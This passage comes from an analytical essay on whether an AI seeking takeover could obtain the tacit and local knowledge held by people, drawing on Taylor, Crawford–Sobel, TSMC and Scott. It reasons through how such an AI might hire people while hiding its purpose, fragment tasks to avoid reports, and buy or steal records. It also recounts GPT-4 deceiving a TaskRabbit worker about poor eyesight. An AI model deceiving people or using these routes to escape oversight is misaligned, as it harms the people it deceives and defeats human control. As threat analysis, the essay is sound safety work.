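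These conversations are probably less useful in total than the number of users suggests. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that more than 70 per cent of messages had nothing to do with work. People describe problems that puzzle them, but seldom the routines they carry out without thinking. A model also can't use what one customer tells it in a conversation with another unless the company trains it on the conversations or gives it access to the stored records. An AI that broke into those records would have a large, disorderly archive of questions, often without the answers that proved right.

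### Hiring the skill instead of learning it

An AI with money may not need to learn a skill, because it could hire people who already have it. Someone who needs a house rewired hires an electrician, says where the sockets should go and has an inspector test the result. An AI would likewise need only to find the right people, describe what it wanted and judge whether it had got it.

AI systems have begun to hire people directly. When researchers tested GPT-4 in 2023, it persuaded a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. A researcher acted on its behalf. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents book people for errands and other physical tasks. A *Wired* reporter who signed up found very little paid work, much of it publicity for AI companies. But an AI doesn't need a special website, since ordinary contractors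 accept orders by email from clients they never meet.

Judging the work can be difficult. A client who can't tell a good weld from a bad one has to pay a second expert to inspect it, and then trust the inspector. Hiring an inspector still takes much less knowledge than welding does.

An AI that hires people for their knowledge depends on them. What a welder learns on the job stays with him, and the AI can't copy it to another site. He can also raise his price, fall ill or leave. The AI needs him alive and reasonably content, as conquerors found with the local intermediaries they relied on.

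Each person the AI hires might notice something wrong. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming suspicious and telling the authorities, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 500 it is over 99 per cent. An AI could make each person less likely to report it by giving them an innocent-looking fragment of the work, and a single report might lead nowhere. But if it divided the work more finely, it would have to do more of the coordination itself, and so would have to understand more.

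An organisation can direct a great deal of skilled work while hiding its purpose. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Young women at Oak Ridge in Tennessee watched dials and turned knobs on the machines that separated uranium, without being told why. But the project had a government's money and wartime discipline, and it still failed to keep the secret from the Soviet Union.

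### What insiders could and could not hand over

Soviet intelligence had at least eight spies in the Manhattan Project, according to *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy.

So insiders can give away even closely guarded secrets. But the Soviet Union took four years to get from the description to a bomb, about as long as the Americans had taken without a description. It first had to find uranium, build reactors and train people to run them. Its scientists also had to repeat many of the measurements, partly because they could not be sure the information was genuine. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to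 two years.

In a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used such cases to argue that documents do not convey everything the staff of a weapons laboratory know. The Soviet delay is only moderate evidence for this, since a country short of uranium would have been slow to build a bomb even with perfect instructions.

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets from TSMC, Ball's example of a company whose knowledge an AI could not get. The secrets concerned TSMC's most advanced process, which was about to enter production. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* reports that the case involved nine engineers and more than 1,000 confidential images. One of the accused had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-making equipment. The prosecutors alleged that he wanted to help Tokyo Electron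 improve its machines and win orders from TSMC.

The leak shows that TSMC's written secrets are not safe. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider could make the chips, because the supplier that allegedly benefited already understood the machines and lacked only a few facts.

### Moving a chip factory to Arizona

TSMC itself has tried to reproduce its knowledge in a new place, at a factory in Arizona that it announced in 2020. It had the documents and had ordered its own experts to help. Vigilante's essay against industrial policy, *In a knowledge economy, the supply chains that matter*, points out that the factory uses the same machines and process recipes as those in Taiwan.

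In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production at the company's Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment. He said technicians would come from Taiwan to train them. The company also sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training. By the summer of 2024, *The New York Times* reported, about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

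Vigilante, who names no source, writes that wafers cost 30 to 50 per cent more than in Taiwan and that yields (the share of chips on each wafer that work) have been slow to rise. The claim about yields is probably wrong. In October 2024 Bloomberg, citing Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, reported that yields in trial production were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. In January 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that volume production had begun in the previous quarter, with yields comparable to Taiwan's. TSMC has an interest in reporting good news, but its customers would soon have noticed a false claim.

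The extra cost is real, but its size is uncertain. Lisa Su, whose company AMD buys chips from the plant, said in July 2025 that they cost between 5 and 20 per cent more. Su was talking about what a customer pays and Vigilante about what a wafer costs, so both figures could be right. Neither measures missing skill, because building, wages and supplies would cost more in Arizona even if every worker there were as good as the best in Taiwan.

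Vigilante treats the transfer of staff as an admission that the plant lacked tacit knowledge. That is plausible, but nobody tried to run the plant on documents alone, so nobody knows how much longer that would have taken. The experts passed the knowledge across the Pacific in under four years from the start of construction, with a delay of about a year. This is far less than the decades Lee imagined, but Lee was asking what would happen if the experts had vanished.

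An AI's ability to build chip factories would depend heavily on whether TSMC's staff were working for it, knowingly or not. With their help, it could build factories as TSMC does, by sending people who have done it before. An AI that had only stolen the recipes might be in a worse position than TSMC's Arizona plant in 2023, which had the recipes and the machines and could call staff in Taiwan for help.

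## What happens when the people who know hold back?

TSMC could order its experts to teach the staff in Arizona, and the experts taught them. But people often withhold some of what they know when they expect to lose by sharing it, and whoever is asking may not be able to tell. An AI would face the same problem if the people it depended on knew why it wanted their help.

### Hiding how fast the work can be done

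The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), wrote about "soldiering", factory slang for deliberately working slowly. He thought some of it was laziness, but most was aimed at "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done". He claimed that many workers did only a third to a half of a proper day's work, though he may have exaggerated, since he made his living selling a solution to the problem.

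He put much of the blame on employers, who had a fixed idea of how much a worker should earn in a day. When a man paid by the piece earned more, they cut the rate per piece, and he had to work harder for the same money. After two or three cuts, he held back his output to prevent another. Older workers taught younger ones to do the same and put pressure on anybody who worked too fast.

The sociologist Donald Roy saw this firsthand during 11 months as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944–45, which he described in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. On well-priced jobs, the operators stopped at about $1.25 an hour because they believed the shop would cut the piece rate if they earned more. On badly priced jobs, where even hard work would earn little more than the guarantee, they took it easy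 and collected the 85 cents. Roy's own hourly earnings clustered around these two figures.

Managers who studied the shop's records would have found that even the best operators rarely earned much over $1.25, and might have assumed they couldn't earn more. On a job where a good operator could have earned $2, the records would have understated his ability by more than a third.

Taylor's solution when workers held back what they knew was to make managers collect this "traditional knowledge" themselves, by timing each movement and turning the best methods into rules. He boasted that nobody had ever gone on strike under his system, but in August 1911, workers at the army's Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out over a stopwatch study. Congress later barred such studies in army workshops.

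### Following the instructions exactly

Workers can also cause trouble by doing exactly what the rules say, a tactic known as work-to-rule. Managers find this hard to punish because the workers are following instructions. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who protested by obeying every traffic regulation, which brought traffic to a halt. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, workers dropped the quicker methods they had devised and went back to the engineers' official procedures.

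Work-to-rule shows that official instructions leave out much of what keeps work moving, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge is tacit. The Caterpillar workers could probably have written down at least some of their quicker methods. Part of the delay may also come from following rules that people normally skip, such as duplicate checks. An AI with only the manuals might therefore start out as slow as workers who follow them to the letter, but it could look for its own shortcuts.

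Scott thought that the more strictly an authority prescribes how people work, the more they need to rely on unofficial practices to make the prescription appear to succeed. In *The slovenly wilderness*, an essay on Scott's book, Horning expects new local knowledge to grow up similarly around AI systems. This seems likely where a system is too rigid to learn from the people who work around it. But a system that records their corrections could absorb the new knowledge too.

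*Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes a Malaysian rice-growing village where Scott lived for about two years. Poor villagers rarely confronted the rich openly. Instead, they dragged their feet, pretended not to understand, pilfered, and agreed to things and then didn't do them. People can do all of this without an organisation, and they can deny doing it.

Holding back worked well against the official Islamic tithe, because the collectors relied on what farmers told them about their own land and harvests. It did not stop combine harvesters from taking over the poor villagers' harvest work. Some of the women who transplanted rice tried refusing to work for farmers who hired the machines, but gave in when the farmers threatened to bring in labourers from outside who had the same skill. By 1980 combines harvested about 80 per cent of the region's rice.

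### The ratchet effect

Economists call the problem in Taylor's factories the ratchet effect. Good results this year raise the target for next year, so people who could do better have a reason to hide it. Soviet factory managers had the same reason to hide spare capacity, because planners based each year's target on what the factory had achieved the year before.

Suppose a shop pays $1 a piece and most operators make 120 pieces a day. One operator could make 200, but would want at least $40 a day for the extra effort. When he speeds up, he earns an extra $80 a day, so he is $40 a day better off after accounting for the effort. Then management notices and cuts the rate to 60 cents. He now has to make 200 pieces to earn his old $120, which leaves him $40 a day worse off than if he had never sped up. If the cut comes after 20 days and he stays for another 230, he gains $800 before the cut and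 loses $9,200 after it.

The worker would speed up if he believed the price would stay at $1, but the employer stands to gain by promising this and then cutting the price. Taylor noted that workers who had seen prices cut before were hard to convince. People are also more tempted to hide their ability the longer they expect to work under the same master, so a ruler that looked permanent would face more of this. A contractor who does one job for an unknown client and never hears from them again has much less to fear from doing it well, so an AI that hired people this way would largely avoid the ratchet effect.

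### How much can a biased informant convey?

The ratchet effect is about what people reveal through their work. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled what people reveal through "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check.

Suppose a foreman knows what a repair will cost, while headquarters knows only that every figure from zero to $100,000 is equally likely. Headquarters wants to pay exactly what the repair costs, and the foreman wants $5,000 more. Both sides know this, and each is worse off the further the payment is from what they want. If headquarters believed any exact figure the foreman reported, he would add $5,000 to the true cost. Headquarters would learn to subtract the $5,000, he would add more, and headquarters would soon be unable to infer the cost from his figures.

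Vague reports can still be honest. At best, the foreman can report one of three sizes of repair:

| Report | Actual cost | What headquarters pays |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to about $13,300 | $6,700 |
| Medium | $13,300 to $46,700 | $30,000 |
| Large | Over $46,700 | $73,300 |

A foreman whose repair costs $13,300 would like $18,300. That is halfway between the payments for a small and a medium repair, so he has no reason to prefer either report. A foreman whose repair costs less would like to exaggerate slightly, but his only way to exaggerate is to call the repair medium, which would bring him much more than he wants.

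The same balance has to hold at every boundary. If *b* is the informant's bias as a fraction of the whole range, each band must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* bands, of which the narrowest has width *w*, the widths add up to

*Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

Since *w* must be more than zero, *N* bands are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven distinguishable messages, and a bias of 0.05 allows three, as in the foreman's case. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys no information.

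People who knew that an AI meant to harm them would have a very large bias on many questions, and under the model their unchecked reports on those questions would be worthless. But the bias depends on the question. An engineer who hates the AI may still want a dam's gates to work because her family lives below the dam, and she would then have no reason to mislead anyone about the gates. An AI that kept supplying electricity to humans as well as to itself would get honest answers to many of its questions about power stations.

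### Refusing to train the replacement

Workers have a new reason to hold back, because their employers can use what they reveal to train AI systems. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested how much knowing this affects workers. They showed each of 1,039 American workers one of two short videos about AI in the workplace. Both explained what AI could do, but only one added that companies could train it on recordings of their employees.

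The workers who learned this scored 35 per cent higher on an index of unwillingness to share, which covered tasks such as documenting their work or recording a demonstration. They also scored 19 per cent higher on an index of slowing down and avoiding monitored systems, but that difference could easily have been chance. The workers were reporting their intentions, which may differ from what they would do at work.

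A later version of the experiment, with 971 people, used real money. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that researchers offered participants $10 for permission to train AI on survey answers they had already given. The participants earned part of their income from surveys, so by accepting they would have helped train a competitor. Of those who had seen the video about training, 41 per cent refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that people are more likely to hold back when they understand the purpose, though most of those who saw the video still sold.

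In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people's willingness to share know-how with AI and with other people. They had 61 professionals work through a realistic problem, such as an employee's private complaint or a customer's demand for a discount. Software then summarised each participant's know-how, and the participant said whether their organisation could reuse it. Participants were less likely to agree to reuse by AI systems than by human professionals. Those who refused reuse by AI often worried about losing control or being replaced.

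Surveys by companies with something to sell are weaker evidence. Workplace Journal (2025) describes a survey by Adaptavist, which sells workplace software and advice. In it, 35 per cent of 4,000 office workers said they were guarding knowledge to protect their jobs. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this was due to AI, because people were already guarding knowledge to protect their pay in Taylor's day.

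Some employees have also resisted openly. In April 2026 Meta began recording the keystrokes, mouse movements and screens of its American employees to train AI agents. A company memo told staff they could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Employees put up flyers about an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and started a petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Meta then let them pause the recording for half an hour at a time and ask to leave the programme. It later paused the whole programme, but the reason was a data leak, according to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

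In spring 2026, a program called colleague.skill became popular in China. It "distils" a worker's messages and documents into an AI agent that imitates how that person works. Within days, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, responded with an "anti-distillation" tool. In China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, she objects to turning people into a file that works for the company forever without pay. Her tool rewrites a document so that it looks complete but contains only "correct but useless nonsense", while the worker keeps the real version. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the tool drew over four million views, which indicates interest but not how many people handed in doctored documents. A capable AI would probably notice that such a document was empty, but it could not recover what the worker had left out from the document itself.

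Withholding knowledge from an AI is harder when people also use it to do their work. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, give the example of a support worker who replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with one that makes an exception for a customer in hardship. The correction goes into a log, becomes a model answer for similar cases, and may help train the next assistant. By then nobody can easily remove it. To keep that judgement to herself, the worker would have to let the bad reply go out or stop using the assistant.

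Sarah O'Connor argues in her Straits Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) that experts have more leverage than they may expect. The investment firm Bridgewater found that general AI models picked out relevant news correctly only about half the time, while a smaller model that its experts helped to train was right about 85 per cent of the time. O'Connor concludes that companies need their experts' consent and active help. That may be true of Bridgewater, but the customer support assistant in Brynjolfsson's study learned from transcripts of ordinary work.

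### How refusals break down

Payment can overcome many refusals, if the worker trusts whoever is paying. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers*, describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Peter Landry in which a worker must help train the AI that will end his job. He can delay the training while doing his normal work well. In the model, a large enough bonus on completion removes the delay, provided he believes he will get it. An AI that had openly seized power would struggle to make such a promise believable, since no court could enforce it. It could instead pay in advance or in small instalments.

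Threats are less reliable. In Gans and Landry's model, an employer who fires the worker also loses the help it was trying to get. Whoever makes the threat must also be able to tell unwillingness from inability, which the managers in Roy's shop could not easily do. This is easier when the result can be tested. Stalin's government imprisoned the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and had him design a bomber in captivity, and officials could see whether it flew. Tupolev also had other reasons to cooperate, since he could hope for release, which came in 1941, and could help win a war. A threat would work less well on a technician who claims not to know why a machine keeps failing, because that claim is sometimes true.

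Rivalry among informants matters most when many of them know the same thing. Cullen and colleagues show in a model that if each worker owns the data about their own work, one worker's sale weakens everyone else's position. If any one of them could teach the AI everything, a worker who refuses gains nothing, because a colleague will sell. If five people share a skill and each independently has a 41 per cent chance of refusing, as in the $10 experiment, the chance that all five refuse is 0.41⁵, or about 1 per cent.

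The model implies that workers should own their data jointly and bargain as a group. American actors have gone some way towards this. In 2023 their union won a contract that, according to Cullen and colleagues, bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. But bargaining as a group matters less for facts that only one person knows. The owner of an idle machine can keep quiet about it whatever the other owners do, and to get Hayek's full list, an AI would have to win over each of them.

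Comparing many people's answers exposes lies only if those people have not agreed on a story and do not all gain from the same lie. In 2001, the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts who speak in turn. In their model, a second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions. If both are biased the same way, the listener does no better than by asking only the less biased one. In Roy's shop, comparing the operators' answers would have confirmed the false limit of $1.25, because they all had the same reason to keep to it. An AI would do better to ask a rival firm or try the job itself.

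People cannot choose to withhold knowledge from an AI trying to take over if they do not realise they are helping it. Before Cullen and colleagues showed their videos, fewer than one participant in ten correctly answered all three questions about how much AI depends on data from human work. An AI that hid its aims would meet mainly the ordinary caution that workers show towards employers. To keep this advantage it would have to stay hidden, and a credible public warning could change how people behaved, much as a two-minute video did in the study.

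Withholding would therefore be most dangerous to an AI that had revealed its intentions while it still needed people. Slow work alone might not defeat it, since Taylor's factories made money despite the deliberately slow work he complained about. But technicians in a chip plant could do much more damage by following the manual exactly and leaving out the adjustments it doesn't mention. The AI might be unable to prove that anyone had disobeyed, and it would run short of chips while it worked out which adjustments were missing.

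## Can sensors and digital records replace local informants?

A technician who tells nobody about an adjustment may still leave a record of it. The machine may log the new setting, and the storeroom's computer may show which part he took. Such records are called data exhaust, a by-product of ordinary activity that nobody set out to collect. An AI that could read enough of them might learn how a plant runs without relying on people who could refuse to help.

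### From a trace to something worth knowing

An AI could estimate what is on a supermarket's shelves by subtracting logged sales from recorded deliveries. Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman (2008) compared stock records with the actual goods in 37 shops of one American chain and found that 65 per cent of nearly 370,000 records were wrong, though they counted even a small mismatch as an error. The sales log omits stolen goods, and a cashier may scan one pot of yoghurt four times when the customer has four different flavours. These facts are lost when the data is recorded, and no later step can restore them with certainty.

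More information can be lost in *cleaning*, when someone removes errors and puts the data into a standard form. Sarah Constantin (2024), in *The Great Data Integration Schlep*, gives the example of two identical columns of readings from a machine. The columns may record one sensor twice, in which case an analyst can delete one, or they may come from two sensors that agreed only because a certain setting was off that day. Constantin points out that an analyst can't tell which from the data set alone, so someone has to know the machine.

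A software engineer at a clinical research company replied to Constantin with another example. Doctors running drug trials sometimes insist on recording that a patient stopped treatment by "Investigator Decision". The standard list has only "Physician Decision", so the data cleaners change the entry to that. The engineer thinks the doctors are being fussy, but if the doctors are right that the difference matters, nobody will be able to tell from the cleaned data.

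*Linking* means matching records from different sources, such as recognizing that "NY" in one database is "New York" in another. According to the University at Buffalo's *Re-using work in data integration* (2020), exceptions are so common that adding a third data set takes nearly as much work as joining the first two.

The next step is *modelling*, which means finding patterns that support a conclusion. If a product normally sells three times a day, the chance of no sales for three days is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. An AI that saw this gap could be fairly sure that the shelf was empty. But a product that sells once a week goes three days without a sale about 65 per cent of the time (e^(−3/7)), so the same gap would be almost no evidence that the shelf was empty.

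Finally, the AI needs *feedback* from results. A shop assistant who checks the shelf can correct the stock record, but a sales log can't show that people would have bought a product the shop has never stocked. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system measures. Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* mentions Amazon drivers who hung smartphones in trees to make the company's system register them as closer to the next order than they were.

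### Telling shops when to bake

Despite these losses, companies have run shops from a distance for decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose headquarters used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

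Her husband Randy built the system. He explained in Perishable Pundit's *Pundit's Pulse Of The Industry* that she hadn't wanted a second shop because she couldn't be in both, so he set out to copy her. He found out what the best managers did and turned it into rules that every shop could use, with allowances for local differences. Milk chocolate sold badly on the east coast, for instance, and one shop might sell a lot of brownies while another sold muffins.

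Managers still baked, served customers and supervised the staff. They used the computer for only about five minutes an hour, plus 20 minutes before and after work, according to the company history *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc*. They also gave the system information it needed. Tom Richman's 1987 article in *Inc.* magazine describes a manager starting the day by telling the program whether it was a school day, a holiday or a sale day. Debbi Fields kept visiting shops herself. She sometimes closed one for the day because its cookies weren't soft and chewy enough, according to the biographical entry *Fields, Debbi*. The sales figures would have shown the problem only after customers had stopped coming back.

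It is hard to say whether all this paid off. In 1987 the company made a profit of 18.5 per cent on sales of $87 million. That year it also bought a chain of 119 bakeries, and within four weeks it had used its software to cut the chain's administrative staff from 53 to three. But in 1988 it lost $19 million and closed 85 of its 500 shops, and in 1993 its lenders took almost 80 per cent of the company in exchange for writing off $94 million of debt.

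According to the company history, the causes were fast expansion, high rents, a recession, and Debbi Fields's insistence on managing everything herself instead of selling franchises. Most of these were mistakes about where and how to grow, which the baking software did not decide. So the software probably did save money at existing shops, while the company failed at decisions for which it had much less data. Its later owners emphasized franchising more and began selling the company's own shops in 2004, according to Deseret News' *Key parts of Mrs. Fields' history*.

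Burger King bought the software in 1990. In 2026 it announced Patty, an AI in its workers' headsets that alerts them when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

### Walmart's stock, at home and in Germany

Walmart is a stronger case for centralising. From 1987 it connected its shops to headquarters in Arkansas through the largest private satellite network then in the United States. By 1991 its Retail Link system was automatically generating orders for each shop. Central managers, rather than shop managers, decided what each shop would stock and how much. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a local shopkeeper might once have known best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but that sales data can now give headquarters the advantage.

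Walmart left some decisions about prices and stock to people outside headquarters. Pankaj Ghemawat reports in a 1986 Harvard case study that its shop managers had more freedom over prices than managers at centrally priced chains, so they could respond to nearby rivals. Randy Fields points out that Walmart also gave suppliers its sales data and made them responsible for keeping its shops stocked. The data were in one place, but staff at many companies decided what to send.

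Walmart's annual sales grew from $16 billion to $118 billion in the ten years to January 1998. Across American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Low prices and cheap sites also contributed to Walmart's growth, but its lack of local knowledge probably did not hold it back much.

Walmart did worse in Germany, which it entered in 1997 and left in 2006 at a cost of about $1 billion. It reportedly stocked pillowcases in American sizes, which did not fit German pillows. Strong local discounters and strict planning laws also hurt it, so better local knowledge might not have saved the business. Still, years of data on American shoppers were a poor guide to German ones, and Walmart had to learn about them by making mistakes.

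These cases count against the broadest claim in *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, that running society by rigid systems of data was always going to fail. Such systems have often worked well for selling cookies and ice cream. But shops sell similar things every day and learn the result within hours. An AI trying to take over would repeat most of its decisions far less often.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system, kept up to date with measurements from that system. Operators can use one to test a change before making it in the real plant.

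Google has published results for a model of this kind, a neural network that its engineer Jim Gao trained in 2014 on two years of readings from a data centre. The network used 19 variables, such as the outdoor temperature and the number of pumps running, to predict the ratio of the centre's total energy use to that of its computers. Its average error was 0.004 on a ratio of about 1.1, or 0.4 per cent. Google's AI company DeepMind then used similar models to choose cooling settings, and reported in 2016 that this had cut cooling energy by 40 per cent in a live test.

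By 2018 a later version was controlling the cooling directly, within safety limits that people had set. Its savings grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months as it gathered more data. A data centre is an unusually easy place to do this because one company owns everything in it and has fitted thousands of sensors. It is also one of the places an AI would most need to keep running.

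A model of the power grid stopped matching the real grid on 14 August 2003, in the hours before a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. MISO, which oversaw much of the Midwest's grid, used a program called a state estimator to turn measurements into a model of the whole network every five minutes. The American and Canadian governments' joint investigation (2004) describes what went wrong with the program.

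On the day of the 2003 Northeast blackout, the program that the grid operator MISO used to model the state of its network stopped giving usable results shortly after noon. A line in Indiana was out of service, and nobody had yet linked its status to the model. An analyst corrected the error by hand but forgot to turn the automatic updates back on before going to lunch. When staff restarted the updates at about 2:40 p.m., the model failed again because it showed a line in Ohio as working when it was not. Another organisation, PJM, monitored that line, and MISO staff learned it was out only when one of them telephoned PJM at about 3:30. The program was working again by about 3:40, half an hour before the blackout. The blackout had other causes, including overgrown trees and a failed alarm system at an Ohio utility.

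The episode is mixed evidence for the value of local informants. Twenty minutes before the telephone call, a MISO engineer had worked out from the mismatch in the data which line was probably causing it, but an operator wrongly told him that the line was in service. A more capable AI might have trusted the data sooner. To be certain, though, it would have needed a working connection to PJM's records or somebody there to ask.

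### Recording people at work

Firms have begun to record skilled work in order to train AI. Meta set up a programme to log its employees' keystrokes because its models still had trouble with basic tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to an internal memo reported by BusinessWorld. In the longer term, Meta planned for AI agents to do most of the work, while people directed them and stepped in when something went wrong. The agents would learn from those interventions.

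No results have appeared from Meta's programme to turn employee activity into AI data. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and it was still suspended in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data. Legal scholars told Reuters that no US federal law restricts such monitoring, but that European law would probably prohibit it.

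Keystrokes are of little use for learning manual work, so other companies put cameras on workers' heads. In November 2025 the start-up Build AI released 10,000 hours of video from more than 2,000 factory workers for training robots. A month later the robot company Physical Intelligence reported that adding footage from cameras worn by people roughly doubled its robots' performance in situations that only the footage covered. This is encouraging for copying manual skill, though the situations were household tasks, not factory trades. Build AI's recordings average less than five hours per worker, enough to show the normal routine many times but probably not a fault that occurs once a year.

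### Getting hold of the data

Most valuable records are private, and many aren't in a form an AI could easily read. In 2016 and 2017, Constantin worked for Palantir, a company that combines its customers' data. In factories she found lab notebooks on paper, and machines whose readings never left the machine. She heard that one large aerospace manufacturer kept its quality tests as scans of handwritten forms. Engineers tracked a few measurements and ignored or deleted the rest.

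Getting data from its owners was often the bigger problem. Constantin writes that selling a company software for millions of dollars could be easier than getting the data needed to make it work. Chip makers kept some plants cut off from the internet because they feared spies. One company made would-be suppliers spend over $1 million on a secure room before it had agreed to buy anything. Departments hid data from one another, and some employees obstructed the work because they thought the software would replace them. At least a third of Palantir's staff worked on site with customers, largely to negotiate over such problems. Constantin concludes that AI will spread through industry only as fast as people can negotiate, because the work starts almost from scratch with each new company.

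Constantin's readers raised some reasonable objections. One was that a company could give an AI the same access as a human employee, so the AI would need no more negotiation than a new recruit. Another was that AI would soon do much of the data cleaning. Constantin had found the models of 2024 disappointing at this, but AI has become so much better at programming since then that cleaning is probably a far smaller obstacle now. An AI would still face the question about the two identical columns, but could often settle it by checking the machine's wiring diagram or asking a technician.

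A third reader suggested that a very capable AI could ignore existing companies, learn from public research and run its own experiments with robots. Constantin agreed that this might be "potentially the whole game" if an AI could do it. The time the experiments took would then limit the AI, rather than access to records.

An AI trying to take over could buy some records instead of negotiating for access to them. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* that researchers at three American universities found that common workplace monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside companies. The AI could also steal records, since by late 2026 the best AI systems were good enough at hacking that few databases connected to the internet could be considered safe. Paper files and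 isolated plants would be harder to reach. An AI that already worked inside a company, as Ball imagined, might have permission to read most of the records it was looking for.

### Where the records run out

Even an AI with full access to a site's digital systems would find few records of rare events, which are often the dangerous ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think people have an advantage here for now, but an AI could reduce that advantage by combining records from many sites. If a certain machine has a particular fault once in 50 years, a factory with ten of them sees the fault about once every five years. An AI with the logs of a thousand such factories would see about 200 cases a year. Combining records wouldn't help with a fault caused by one building's damp basement, and the AI would need access to a thousand companies' logs.

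Records are also better at showing what people did than why. An AI with the files of a port's permit office could probably identify the clerk who actually decides on permits without asking anyone, because applications would sit still whenever he was on holiday. It might even predict his decisions in ordinary cases. The files would be much less useful for predicting whether he would obey an order from a government he thought illegitimate, because he may never have faced that choice and may not know himself what he would do. Similarly, phone records could show which officers talk to each other every day, but not whom they would follow in a coup.

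Sensors and digital records cover poor and rural places least. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had no birth registration, more than half of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Satellites can fill some of the gap. Neal Jean and colleagues (2016) trained a model on satellite images of five African countries, and it explained up to 75 per cent of the variation in local wealth or spending. Such estimates are good enough for choosing which districts should get aid, but they don't identify who in a village can repair the pump.

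An AI seeking power would care about some such villages, though perhaps not most. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt, a metal used in many batteries, and informal miners dig part of it by hand. Much of what these miners know about where the ore lies and whom they must pay to move it isn't in any database, so an AI that wanted that cobalt would still need someone there to tell it.

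## Can the world be rebuilt so that less local knowledge is needed?

An AI that cannot find out who in a village can repair the pump could replace it with a pump it already understands. If it did so in every village, it would need to understand only one kind of pump instead of thousands. States and companies have often done the same, replacing complicated places with simpler ones. James Scott's best-known example is German forestry, which people usually describe as a failure.

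### The forest that matched the tables

In the eighteenth century, German rulers mainly wanted to know how much timber revenue their forests would yield each year. Officials had traditionally divided a forest into one plot for each year the trees took to grow, and cut one plot a year. But some plots held far more good timber than others, so the income was hard to predict.

*Seeing Like a State* describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted trees more exactly. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and put a nail in every tree. He then used the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Foresters later calculated how much timber a standard tree of each size contained, and drew up tables for estimating the yield of a whole forest.

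The tables fitted a uniform forest better than a real one, so the foresters began growing uniform forests. During the nineteenth century they cleared underbrush, fallen branches and standing dead trees. They replaced mixed woods, in which about three-quarters of the species were broadleaf, with rows of same-age conifers, often all Norway spruce. An inexperienced crew could look after such a forest by following a few written rules, and the chief forester could tell what was in it without leaving his office. Grewe (2011), in *Woodlands*, adds that overcutting showed up at once in a uniform forest but was very difficult to prove in a mixed one.

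Spruce was hardy, grew fast and made valuable timber. Foresters originally planted it to restore worn-out woods, but the first crop, which could take 80 years to mature, was so profitable that few went back to mixed forest. The peasants lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicinal plants.

Scott thinks the first crop did so well largely because it used up nutrients the old forest had built up in the soil. He quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Trees of the same age and species also blew down together in storms, and the insects that live on spruce multiplied. Foresters tried to put back some of what they had removed. They hung nesting boxes to replace hollow trees, and they raised and brought in ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after.

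### How badly did the later crops do?

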